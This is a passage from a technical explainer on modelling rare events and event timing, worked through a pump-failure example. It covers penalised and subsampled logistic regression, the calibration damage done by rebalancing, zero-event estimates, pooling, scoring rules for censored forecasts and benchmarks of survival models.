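| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 53.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28 |

The change is almost inversely proportional to the number of events, and the 20,000-row dataset does little better than the 1,000-row dataset with a similar number of events. The true relative risk in the simulations is about 7, or 700%, so a change of 63 percentage points is only about 9% of it, though King and Zeng call these differences very large.

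A common alternative is Firth's penalty, which reduces bias in the coefficients and keeps them finite. Without a penalty, a feature value that never occurs with an event gets a coefficient of minus infinity. *Bring More Data!* finds that applying Firth's penalty to the planned sample is more cost-effective than collecting data until the coefficient becomes finite. *Solutions to problems of nonexistence of parameter estimates and sparse data bias* adapts the penalty to Poisson regression, which models event counts.

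Firth's penalty can improve a model's coefficients but bias its predicted probabilities. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two groups, in which 5 of 100 people and 1 of 5 people have the event. The penalty is then equivalent to adding half a person to each of the four cells in the table of group by outcome. This raises the average predicted probability from 5.7% to 6.4%, because half of the added people have the event. By the paper's rough approximation, a model with a dozen sensor readings fitted with Firth's penalty would overestimate the pumps' average failure rate by about 13%.

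Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections. The first re-estimates the intercept so that the average prediction matches the observed rate, and the second gives the added observations their own indicator variable. They tested ordinary, penalised and corrected models on simulated data with ten features. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of the predicted probabilities for 3,000 rows, about 30 events and weak effects.

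| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| King and Zeng's preferred method | 1.14 |
| Firth's penalty | 0.97 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.84 |
| Firth's penalty with a re-estimated intercept | 0.82 |
| Firth's penalty with an indicator variable | 0.75 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 |

King and Zeng found their method more accurate than maximum likelihood, but their simulations used only one feature. Maximum likelihood already makes the average prediction equal the observed rate, so a correction that raises the predictions pushes their average too high. Ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients except the intercept towards zero, had the smallest error in 44 of the 45 scenarios. It achieves this by pulling predictions closer together, so it overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones.

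### Keeping all the failures and 5% of the other rows

Since most of the information is in the events, an analyst can discard most of the other rows. For example, the analyst could keep all 48 failure rows and a random 5% of the 3,252 others, or about 163. This saves little computing time here, but it saves money if each row needs an expensive laboratory test of stored oil.

Failures now make up 23% of the rows, so an uncorrected model would predict far too many. Because each negative row had a 5% chance of staying regardless of its features, the odds of failure in the sample are 20 times the true odds for every kind of pump. Logistic regression absorbs this factor in the intercept, and the slopes need no correction:

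- intercept fitted to the sample, without features: log(48/163) = −1.22
- correction: log(0.05) = −3.00
- corrected intercept: −4.22, which corresponds to a failure probability of 1.5% per quarter

This is the estimate from the full data. For other classifiers that output probabilities, dividing the predicted odds by 20 does the same job.

The correction removes the bias but can't restore the discarded information:

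| Negative rows kept | Per failure | Standard error of the intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 0.204 |
| 96 | 2 | 0.177 |
| 163 | 3.4 | 0.164 |
| 240 | 5 | 0.158 |
| 3,252 | 68 | 0.145 |

King and Zeng suggest collecting no more than about two to five non-events per event when data are costly. Wang proves that the loss of statistical efficiency from discarding non-events vanishes in large samples if the retained non-events greatly outnumber the events.

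Another option is to give each retained negative row a weight of 20. Wang shows that this is less precise than correcting the intercept. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000) prove in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling* that ordinary logistic regression is efficient for this kind of sample. King and Zeng still prefer weighting when the form of the model is in doubt, with standard errors that account for the weights.

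Both methods require that, among rows with the same label, the chance of selection does not depend on the features. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease, because the patients are also selected for seeking medical care. For the pumps, sampling the negative rows at different rates in different quarters would require a separate correction for each quarter.

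### Rebalanced training data

Many machine-learning practitioners rebalance their training data until events and non-events are equally common, then use the predicted probabilities without correcting them. They may drop non-events, duplicate events or give events more weight in the loss function. SMOTE, a popular method from 2002, creates artificial events by interpolating between an event row and one of the event rows nearest to it.

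Balancing the pump record by sampling or weighting multiplies the forecast odds of failure by 3,252/48 = 68. A pump with a 1.5% chance of failing in a quarter gets a forecast of about 50%, and one with a 3% chance gets 68%. The ranking of the pumps can stay the same, but a survival curve built from these forecasts will be wrong. A 50% hazard in each quarter implies a 94% probability of failure within a year, compared with about 6% in the record.

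Copying failures adds no information either. If an analyst copies the 48 failures until there are 3,252, software that treats the copies as new observations reports a standard error of 0.025 instead of 0.145. Wang shows that random copying can reduce precision. If each event gets one extra copy on average but the number varies at random, the variance of the coefficients rises by 25%.

In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues tested dropping non-events, duplicating events and SMOTE on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. None consistently improved discrimination, and the median Brier score, a measure of squared forecast error, worsened by 0.03 to 0.08. In one dataset, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so balancing should raise the predicted log odds by log(96/4) = 3.2. For a boosted-tree model, dropping non-events raised them by 3.2 and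 duplicating events by 3.1, so the formula explains nearly all the distortion from these two methods. SMOTE raised them by only 1.6.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found much less damage from SMOTE. Across five datasets and two kinds of tree model, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE and to 0.186 when Liu dropped non-events. But four of the datasets had only two or three non-events per event, so balancing changed their event rates much less than it would for rarer events.

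In the fifth dataset, with 34 events in 2,417 rows, dropping non-events raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the tiny training set, because a second model trained on equally few rows did just as badly. But that training set was also balanced, so the test can't separate the effect of having few rows from the effect of changing the event rate.

The evidence on whether recalibration repairs the damage is mixed. Liu reduced SMOTE's gap to 0.021 by refitting the probabilities on held-out data, but Andersen and colleagues cite 2025 simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully repair resampled models. Dividing the odds by a known factor works when the analyst has dropped non-events at random, but Liu found that it fails for SMOTE, which also changes the features of the events. Recalibrating on held-out data also leaves fewer events for fitting the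 model. Setting aside 30% of the training data, as Liu did, would leave about 34 of the 48 pump failures.

Practitioners often rebalance the training data to catch more of the events. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* obtained similar results by lowering the probability threshold for raising an alarm, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. For example, a maintenance crew could inspect every pump with a predicted risk above 3%.

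*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that new variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the decided comparisons in their inventors' own papers. In independent studies, the gains shrink when researchers use strong models and tuned thresholds. From a random sample of 300 applications, the survey also estimates that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data, which can put copies of test events in the training data and make the results look better than they are.

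### What a single yes/no label loses

A fixed-horizon classifier ignores when each event happened within the horizon, but this loses little when estimating the effects of features. In *A comparison of the logistic risk function and the proportional hazards model*, Green and Symons showed in the 1980s that logistic and Cox coefficients are close when follow-up is short and the disease is rare. *Efficiency of the logistic regression and Cox proportional hazards models* found that, if all subjects have the same censoring time, the two models give almost equally precise estimates unless follow-up is long.

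A calculation for two groups with constant and nearly equal hazards shows why. If a share p of the units has the event by the horizon, the yes/no label retains the following fraction of the information about the log hazard ratio:

efficiency = (1 − p) × [ln(1 − p)]² / p²

| Units that have the event | Information retained |
|---|---|
| 5.9% | 99.97% |
| 20% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 65% |

When few units have failed, the risk set is almost the same at the first failure as at the last. If we already know which units failed, the order of the failures therefore adds almost no information about which group has the higher risk. Order matters when most units fail, because the high-risk units tend to fail first.

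The calculation assumes that every unit has a label, but 364 of the pumps have none. The censoring weights described earlier correct for the missing labels with little loss of precision, since the 48 weighted failures provide about as much information as 46 equally weighted ones.

### When no event has happened

Suppose an owner installs a new model of pump and records no failures in 300 pump-quarters. The maximum likelihood estimate of the failure rate is zero, which doesn't help the owner decide how many spare parts to stock.

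The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure probability when no failures have been seen. If the failure probability per quarter is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n pump-quarters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, or 1% per quarter for the new pump. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

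Adding several upper limits together exaggerates the risk, because an upper limit is not a forecast. Suppose a machine has ten critical parts and runs for 300 quarters without a failure. The rule gives each part an upper limit of 1% per quarter, which adds up to 10%, but applying the rule to the whole machine gives a limit of only 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same objection to combining such limits.

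A Bayesian forecaster can start from a gamma prior, which acts like an earlier record of a failures in b pump-quarters. After d failures in E further pump-quarters, the expected rate is (a + d)/(b + E). For the new pump, d is 0 and E is 300:

| Prior | Expected rate per quarter | 95% upper limit | Probability of failure within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a failure in 0 pump-quarters | 0.17% | 0.64% | 0.7% |
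| One failure in 0 pump-quarters | 0.33% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| A tenth of the old pumps' record | 0.76% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| The old pumps' whole record | 1.33% | 1.7% | 5.2% |

The one-year forecasts differ by a factor of about eight, although the data are the same. Even the first two priors, both common ways of expressing ignorance, give forecasts that differ by a factor of two. The second prior, which is flat, reproduces the rule of three. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) finds that few of the usual uninformative priors do so.

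Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, therefore recommend using all the available information in the prior, and carrying the full range of uncertainty into later calculations instead of a deliberately cautious limit. For the new pump, the main question is how relevant the old pumps are. If the new pump failed at the old average rate, the chance of no failures in 300 pump-quarters would be about 1%, which is fairly strong evidence against giving the old record full weight.

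### Pooling similar units

Pooling applies the same idea to units that have their own records. Suppose the 1,000 pumps are spread evenly over 20 sites, with an average of 2.4 failures and 165 pump-quarters per site. The standard error of the log failure rate is about 0.65 for a typical site estimated from its own record, and 0.14 for the average estimated from all the sites together. Using the average for every site is precise but ignores real differences between them.

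Partial pooling forecasts each site's rate as a weighted average of its own record and the average across sites. If the sites' true rates vary by about 50% around the average, the matching gamma prior has a = 4 and b = 275. Each site's own record then gets 165/(165 + 275) = 38% of the weight. A site with no failures gets a forecast of 0.9% per quarter, where its own record alone would give zero, and a site with six failures gets 2.3% instead of 3.6%.

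Pooling assumes that nothing known in advance sets a site apart. If one site pumps seawater, pulling its forecast towards the average of the freshwater sites could hide a real danger, unless the model includes water type as a feature. The amount of pooling also depends on how much the true rates vary, which is hard to estimate from 48 failures. If the rates have a standard deviation of 50% of their mean, the expected variance of the failure counts is 3.8, compared with 2.4 if all sites have the same rate, and that difference is hard to detect with 20 sites.

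Pooling also treats failures at different sites as independent evidence. If one hard winter caused many of the 48, they are weaker evidence about an ordinary year than 48 independent failures would be. Adding records from other years would fix this, but adding more sites from the same winter would not.

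## How forecasts of event timing are scored

A pump given a 1.5% chance of failing this quarter will probably keep working, even if the forecast was wrong. Only a large set of forecasts can show how good such probabilities are, and the result depends on the measure used. Some measures test only discrimination, meaning how well forecasts rank units or times with the event above those without it. Others also respond to calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they truly believe.

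### The concordance index

The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs that a model ranks correctly. In an example from Chen, device A fails after 2 days, device B fails after 10, and device C is still working when its observation ends after 6. A failed before the other two, but nobody knows whether B or C lasts longer, so only the pairs A–B and A–C count. A model that rates A as riskier than B but safer than C ranks one of the two pairs correctly and scores 0.5, the average score for random guessing.

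The concordance index depends only on the order of the predicted event times, so a model could predict every time to be twice its true value and still score highly, as Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. They reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not match the papers' stated aims.

For models whose ranking of units changes over time, a time-dependent version of the index compares survival probabilities at the time of each event, but it can favour a false forecast. Suppose again that newly overhauled pumps fail at twice the normal rate for six months and at half the normal rate afterwards. In month 7, fewer of them have survived, but those still working are now less likely to fail than other pumps. The index is highest for a forecast that wrongly gives overhauled pumps a higher survival probability than other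 pumps from month 6. In an example from *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the true distribution scored 0.541 and a false one 0.749.

### Good ranking with bad calibration

Suppose 100 heavily loaded pumps each have a 10% chance of failing within a year, and 900 others each have a 1% chance. In the year, 10 of the first group and 9 of the second fail, and no pump leaves the study early. The table shows the scores of three forecasts. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen failed pump had a higher forecast probability of failure than a randomly chosen working one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). The log score is the mean of −ln(p), where p is the forecast probability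 of the actual outcome. Lower Brier and log scores are better.

| Forecast | Heavily loaded | Others | ROC area | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 10% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.0179 | 0.083 |
| Five times too high | 50% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.0354 | 0.142 |
| Same for every pump | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.0186 | 0.094 |

The exaggerated forecast scores better than the uniform one on ranking but worse on the other two measures. Dividing the exaggerated forecast by five would correct it completely, but rescaling the uniform forecast would still give every pump the same value.

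Published models show similar gaps. Da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, refitted a Cox model of hard-drive failure with a concordance index of 0.96. It predicted that 3.1% of drives would fail within 12 months, but 4.3% did. They measured this on the data used to fit the model, so it shows poor fit and doesn't test the model's forecasts. They also compared two models of loan default. The one with the better concordance index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse Brier score averaged over horizons (0.547 against 0.481), although with only two models the reversal could be due to chance. Both Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would normally get, so something was probably wrong with both models or with the correction for censoring.

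### The Brier score with censored units

In the original pump record, 364 pumps have no known one-year outcome. The censoring weights introduced earlier for training labels also work for scoring, where they multiply the squared errors. Here are the scores of two forecasts that give every pump the same probability:

| Treatment of the 364 pumps | Forecast of 5.9% | Forecast of 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
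| Dropped | 0.0701 | 0.0698 |
| Replaced through censoring weights | 0.0553 | 0.0555 |

Dropping the pumps makes the biased 7.5% forecast look better. The differences are small because most of the score comes from chance, which no forecast can remove. Even a 0% forecast would have a weighted score of 0.0587.

Brier scores at different horizons are also hard to compare, because more units have had the event by later horizons. Da Silva and Alvares modelled when users abandon an online community, and their model's score worsened from 0.163 at 12 months to 0.194 at 36 months. The score of a reference forecast that ignored all features worsened too, from 0.189 to 0.226, so the model's relative advantage hardly changed.

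The weighted Brier score is proper only if the weights are correct. Rindt and colleagues constructed a case in which censoring depended on a feature but the weights did not, and a false distribution scored better (0.204) than the true one (0.220). Making the weights depend on features requires fitting a second model to predict censoring. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that the score is proper if this second model is correct. They also advise against computing the weights from the forecast being scored, which reversed some rankings in their experiments.

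Even a correct score can test a forecast only over the follow-up period. The three Weibull models described earlier would all get the same one-year Brier score, even though their median lifetimes are 3.4, 11.5 and 131 years.

### The log score and information gain

For censored data, the log score is the negative of a unit's contribution to the log-likelihood. With the slot probabilities fitted to the pump record, a pump that fails in quarter 2 scores −ln 0.0198 = 3.92, and one that leaves after quarter 2 scores −ln 0.970 = 0.03. Rindt and colleagues prove that this score is proper under independent censoring. It doesn't require a model of which units leave. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

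Densities and slot probabilities are in different units, so comparing a continuous-time model with a time-slot classifier requires converting both forecasts to probabilities for the same slots.

Seismologists usually report the log score as information gain per earthquake. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations* (2019) gives the gain of model A over model B for earthquake i as

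IGᵢ = ln λ_A − ln λ_B − (N_A − N_B)/N

The first two terms are the log rates that the models forecast for the place and time of the earthquake. N_A and N_B are the total numbers of earthquakes forecast, and N is the number observed. The last term penalises a model that forecasts high rates everywhere.

In the earlier example with events on days 60, 62, 65 and 150, the Hawkes process and the constant-rate model both give an expected count of about four, so the last term is close to zero.

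| Day of the event | Hawkes rate ÷ constant rate | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 62 | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| 65 | 3.87 | 1.35 |
| 150 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The mean gain is 0.23, so the Hawkes process gave the events a rate about 1.25 times the comparison model's, on geometric average. The standard error of the mean is about 0.54, more than twice the gain. *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts* (2008) uses base-2 logarithms, which would give a mean gain of 0.33 bits.

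In a common form of earthquake test, each forecaster submits only the expected number of events in each grid cell, and the testers calculate the likelihood as if the counts were independent and Poisson. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) objects that this turns every forecast into a Poisson process. An ETAS model would get no credit for predicting that aftershocks cluster within the forecast period.

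### The continuous ranked probability score

The log score ignores how close the rest of a forecast's probability was to the actual date. Suppose a pump fails in quarter 4, and two forecasts both gave that quarter a 20% chance. The first put most of the remaining probability on quarter 3 and the second put most of it on quarter 1, but both get the same log score.

| Forecast for quarters 1 to 4 | Log score | Continuous ranked probability score |
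|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 60%, 20% | 1.61 | 0.69 quarters |
| 60%, 10%, 10%, 20% | 1.61 | 1.49 quarters |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over all horizons:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

Here F(t) is the forecast probability of an event by time t, and the second term is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. For the first forecast, with failures at the ends of quarters, the sum is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.69. The result is in units of time, and the penalty is smaller for a near miss than for a wide one.

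An early adaptation of the score to censored data was not proper, because it stopped the integral at the censoring time for censored units but not for units that had the event. If observation of every pump ends after a year, a forecaster gets the best score under this rule by claiming that all the surviving pumps will fail at the one-year mark. Jonkers and colleagues remove this incentive by stopping the integral at one year for every pump. When censoring times vary, they weight later times by the probability that the unit would still have been under observation.

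### A high ROC area with mostly false alarms

Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of the units that will have the event and 5% of the others. If its risk scores are normally distributed with equal variance in the two groups, the area under its ROC curve is 0.96. The table shows the results for 10,000 units.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
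| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The ROC area is the same in every row because it depends on how the model ranks a unit with the event against one without it, not on how many of each there are. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 units without the event for each one with it, so false alarms from 5% of the event-free units far outnumber true alarms from 80% of the units with the event. With a stricter threshold, at which only 0.5% of event-free units set off an alarm, the same model detects 46% of the events and about half of its alarms are true.

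Recall is the share of events that the model catches, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. Suppose 3 of 1,000 units have the event and a model ranks them 1st, 5th and 20th. Precision at those points is 1/1, 2/5 and 3/20, and the average is 0.52. The area under the ROC curve for the same ranking is 0.993.

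Many machine-learning researchers prefer the precision-recall area to the ROC area for rare events. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that it is generally better for comparing models. In the example, moving the second event up from 5th to 4th place adds 0.033 to the precision-recall area, while moving the third from 20th to 19th adds 0.003. Each move adds 0.0003 to the ROC area. The extra weight on the top of the list suits a crew that can inspect only five pumps, but McDermott and colleagues warn that this weighting can favour improvements for groups in which the event is more common. Neither area measures how well the predicted probabilities are calibrated.

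### Alarms with a required warning time

Suppose a maintenance crew needs at least 7 days' notice to act on a warning. Each alarm lasts 30 days, and repeats during that time are ignored. A pump fails and is repaired on days 100, 200 and 300. The model raises alarms on days 80, 81, 82, 197 and 250.

If the analyst scores each day separately and counts an alarm as correct when a failure follows within 30 days, four of the five alarms are correct and precision is 80%. For the crew, the first three alarms count as one, which came 20 days before the failure. The alarm on day 197 came too late, the one on day 250 was false, and the third failure had no warning. Counted this way, precision and recall are both one in three.

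The rules about repeats, duration and notice can change these figures a lot, so the analyst should set the rules before seeing the results. Comparing the figures with those of a trivial strategy is also useful. For example, an alarm every 30 days, starting on day 0, would give timely warning of all three failures with 13 alarms in the year, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 23%.

### Scoring that stops when the event happens

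A question such as "Will this company default within ten years?" can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Suppose an analyst opens 1,000 such questions, each about a company with a 1% chance of defaulting per year, and after one year scores only the resolved ones. About ten have resolved, all of them yes, so even perfect forecasts look far too low.

Averaging a question's weekly scores can distort forecasters' incentives even after every question has closed. Suppose a question runs for at most two weeks, the forecaster gives a probability each week, and scoring stops if the event happens. The question's score is the average over the weeks it was open. If the event happens in week 1, that week's forecast counts for the whole score, and otherwise for half. A forecaster who believes the first week's chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/2) = 18%. Adding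 the weekly scores instead of averaging them removes the problem.

Hoga and Lehmann show that the time of payment can have a similar effect. Suppose a company has a probability p of defaulting within two years, including a probability q of defaulting in the first. The forecaster reports a probability G and gets a reward, reduced by the squared error, as soon as the answer is known. A payoff after one year is worth 1 + r times as much to the forecaster as the same payoff after two. The expected loss has three parts:

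- default in year 1: q × (1 + r) × (1 − G)²
- default in year 2: (p − q) × (1 − G)²
- no default: (1 − p) × G²

The first two add up to (p + qr)(1 − G)². Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives (p + qr)(1 − G) = (1 − p)G, so the best report is

G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

If p is 30% and q is 20%, the best report is 0.32/1.02 = 31.4% at a discount rate of 10%, and 36.4% at a rate of 50%. If r = 0 or q = 0, the best report is the true probability, p. The formula holds for any strictly proper score, because discounting gives a default more weight than its true probability. If the question is instead whether the company will survive both years, it can resolve early only as no, so the bias is downward and the best report at a 10% discount rate is 68.6% rather than 70%.

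Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar theorem for forecasts of the date itself. If F(t) is the true probability of an event by time t and the forecaster discounts the CRPS continuously at rate r, the best report is

G(t) = F(t) × E[exp(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[exp(−rT)]

This is never below F(t). If an event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, a forecaster with a 10% annual discount rate should report a 62% chance that it happens in the first five.

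### The evidence from Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann used data from Metaculus to test whether people respond to this incentive. Metaculus is an online forecasting platform that awards reputation points by a logarithmic score soon after each question resolves. They sorted 2,005 yes/no questions by hand and found 775 with a scheduled resolution date and 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened. The main analysis covers about 216,000 forecasts by 202 active forecasters. It compares each person's calibration on the two kinds of question, weights the questions to balance their topics, and averages the differences across people. The table gives the average forecast that the fitted model implies for events that happened with a given frequency.

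| Observed frequency | Scheduled questions | Questions that could resolve yes early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The difference in slope between the two calibration lines is −0.129, with a standard error of 0.012. This difference changes little if the analysis keeps only each person's first or last forecast on a question. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that removing the extra miscalibration would improve the Brier score by at least 3.5%.

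There is strong evidence that forecasts on these questions were too high, but weaker evidence that impatience was the cause. The study is observational, and people may instead overestimate how soon things change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that such a bias should not reverse when a question can resolve early only as "no". Forecasts on 197 questions of that kind tended to be too low, but the pattern was less clear and most of the questions were about competitions.

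The size of the effect is also hard to explain by discounting alone. In the two-period formula, q cannot exceed p, so the gap at 30% requires a discount rate of at least 17% and the gap at 70% requires nearly 60%, even though half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their estimate is, if anything, too low, because most people prefer to be honest and some may not have noticed the incentive. The tournament provides little evidence either way for rare events, since the gap at 10% is only one percentage point.

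They discuss four remedies:

- **Raising later rewards** to offset discounting works only if the organiser knows each forecaster's discount rate.
- **Waiting until a fixed date** to score and reward everyone is the option they prefer for most purposes. The date has to be near enough for forecasters to care, and a few fixed dates give less information than a full distribution. A forecaster whose prediction comes true early may still gain a reputation at once.
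- **Removing rewards** also removes the incentive to be accurate, and reputation would still matter.
- **Correcting the forecasts afterwards** requires knowing how much each forecaster misreports.

### When forecasts are judged after disasters

Public attention has a similar effect to discounting, because people mostly examine forecasts after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of warning, and the scientists won their final appeal only in 2015.

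If an inquiry looked only at the 19 pumps that failed in the earlier example, the true probabilities would look poor, averaging 5.7%. The forecast that was five times too high would look better, averaging 29%, and a forecast of 100% for every pump would look perfect.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data. One forecaster knows the true distribution, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every forecast of a quantity whose standard deviation is 1.

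| Mean CRPS | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

If forecasts are scored only on extreme outcomes, a forecaster who always predicts extremes will win. Multiplying a proper score by any weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, and forecasters then score best by reporting the true density multiplied by that weight. Discounting is a special case in which the weights fall over time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation, because even calibrated forecasts will seem too low for the extreme events.

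It is safe to group cases by their forecasts. For example, an inquiry could take all the pumps with a forecast near 10% and check whether about a tenth of them failed. Analysts who care mainly about extremes can also build that emphasis into the score, for example by integrating the CRPS only over values above a high threshold. This restored the correct ranking in the simulation. However, a weighted score may not detect a bad forecast any sooner. In several of Lerch and colleagues' experiments, tests based on the ordinary log score were at least as good at identifying the true distribution as those based on weighted scores.

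## Simulations and benchmarks of survival models and classifiers

In a simulation, the analyst knows each unit's true survival function, so they can measure a forecast's error as its distance from that function. This requires no censoring weights and adds no noise from which units happened to fail. The true function is unknown for real data, but real data contain irregularities that the designer of a simulation would not think to include.

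### Simulated survival curves

Kvamme and Borgan simulated units with hazards that could rise steadily, stay level or move in waves, depending on 45 features. They compared three neural networks, including the slot-probability and discrete-hazard models described earlier. The third, which they introduced, assumes a constant hazard within each time slot but trains on the exact event and censoring times. The training sets had 3,000, 10,000 or 50,000 units, the grids had 5, 25, 100 or 250 slots, and censoring was fixed at 37%. The main measure was the mean squared difference between predicted and true survival probabilities at 1,000 points in time, for 100,000 test units.

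The size of the training set and the number of slots mattered much more than the choice of model. Coarse grids worked better with small training sets, but finer ones could be used as the sets grew. The discrete-hazard model did slightly better than the slot-probability model. The constant-hazard model had the lowest error with 3,000 training units, and the discrete-hazard model had the lowest with 10,000 or 50,000, but these differences were also small.

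With five slots, the forecasts were very poor if the survival curve was left as a series of steps, and much better with interpolation. To see why, suppose the true curve falls evenly from 1 to 0 and a model gets every slot boundary exactly right. With five slots, the stepped curve is still wrong by almost 0.2 just before each boundary, and its root-mean-square error is 0.115. With 25 slots, that error is 0.023. For the pumps, whose survival curve falls by only 5.9 percentage points in a year, it would be under 0.01 even with four slots. Interpolation therefore has little effect on this measure when events are rare, although it still matters to a crew that wants to know which week to visit.

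Interpolation also made the results less sensitive to the grid. Kvamme and Borgan fitted each model 80 times, with different grids and random starts. The best stepped forecasts were almost as good as the best interpolated ones, but the worst stepped forecasts were much worse than the worst interpolated ones. An earlier simulation by Gensheimer and Narasimhan, who developed Nnet-survival, found no effect of slot width. That simulation used a single yes/no feature and measured only how well the model ranked units at one year, so it could hardly have detected this problem.

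Because the censoring rate never changed, these simulations can't show how the models compare when events are rare. Ngwa and colleagues did vary the event rate in the simulations described earlier, and their pooled logistic regression estimated coefficients most accurately at the lowest rate. But that rate was 10%, which is still fairly common, and accurate coefficients are not the same as accurate forecasts.

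Kvamme and Borgan also compared the networks with other models on five medical data sets. Events were rarest in a study of Wilms' tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, where 14% of 4,028 patients had the event. The integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over horizons, was 0.0791 for Cox regression and between 0.0738 and 0.0748 for the three networks. DeepSurv, which replaces the linear part of a Cox model with a neural network, scored 0.0745, so most of the improvement seems to come from allowing nonlinear effects, which doesn't require time slots.

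### Nineteen survival models on 34 data sets

Researchers who propose a model usually also choose the data and tune the competitors, which can bias the comparison. Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*. They had no new model to promote, and they invited the software's maintainers to comment on the settings. They compared 19 models on 34 data sets, each with at least 100 events and fewer features than units. Every model got the same tuning budget per adjustable parameter, and the experiment involved nearly 20,000 tuning runs.

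No model did significantly better than Cox regression. Four models had a better average rank than Cox when tuned and scored on concordance, including a random survival forest and an ordinary parametric model. Only two had a better average rank on the integrated Brier score. These were CoxBoost, which builds up a Cox model in small steps, and the oblique random survival forest, whose trees split on combinations of features. Several machine-learning models that matched Cox regression on concordance ranked lower on the Brier score.

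The models may still differ in performance. The test compares average ranks, so a model that wins by a lot on a few data sets and loses narrowly on the rest ends up with a poor average rank. Burk and colleagues note that machine learning improved accuracy in individual cases. They recommend starting with a simple model and checking whether a complex one is worth the extra effort.

The benchmark is least informative for its rarest events. When a model crashed or ran out of time or memory, Burk and colleagues gave it the score of the Kaplan–Meier curve, which ignores all features. This happened often on the two data sets with the lowest event rates, which were also among the largest:

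| Data set | Units | Events | Share with the event | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-drive failure | 52,422 | 2,885 | 5.5% | Five models, including the oblique forest, failed in every run |
| Fatty liver disease | 12,446 | 1,018 | 8.2% | The oblique forest failed in 9 of 15 runs when tuned for the Brier score |

Cox regression never failed, so its rank on these data sets partly reflects how well the software handled large files. The ranking might be different on a computer with enough memory.

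The benchmark also can't show whether to use a survival model or a classifier, because none of the 19 models was a classifier trained on unit-period data. Burk and colleagues left out deep-learning models such as DeepHit because they could not run them reliably.

### Pretrained classifiers on 54 data sets

Kim and colleagues did include classifiers, testing two tabular foundation models, MITRA and TabPFN, and the boosted-tree program XGBoost on 54 data sets with fixed features. Half of the data sets had fewer than about 480 units. The researchers used each program as a single yes/no classifier with the horizon as a feature, as a discrete-hazard model, and as a multi-class classifier. The table shows averages for some of the 17 models.

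| Model | Concordance | Integrated Brier score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRA, horizon as a feature | 0.699 | 0.152 | 5.5 |
| TabPFN, discrete hazard | 0.675 | 0.156 | 6.0 |
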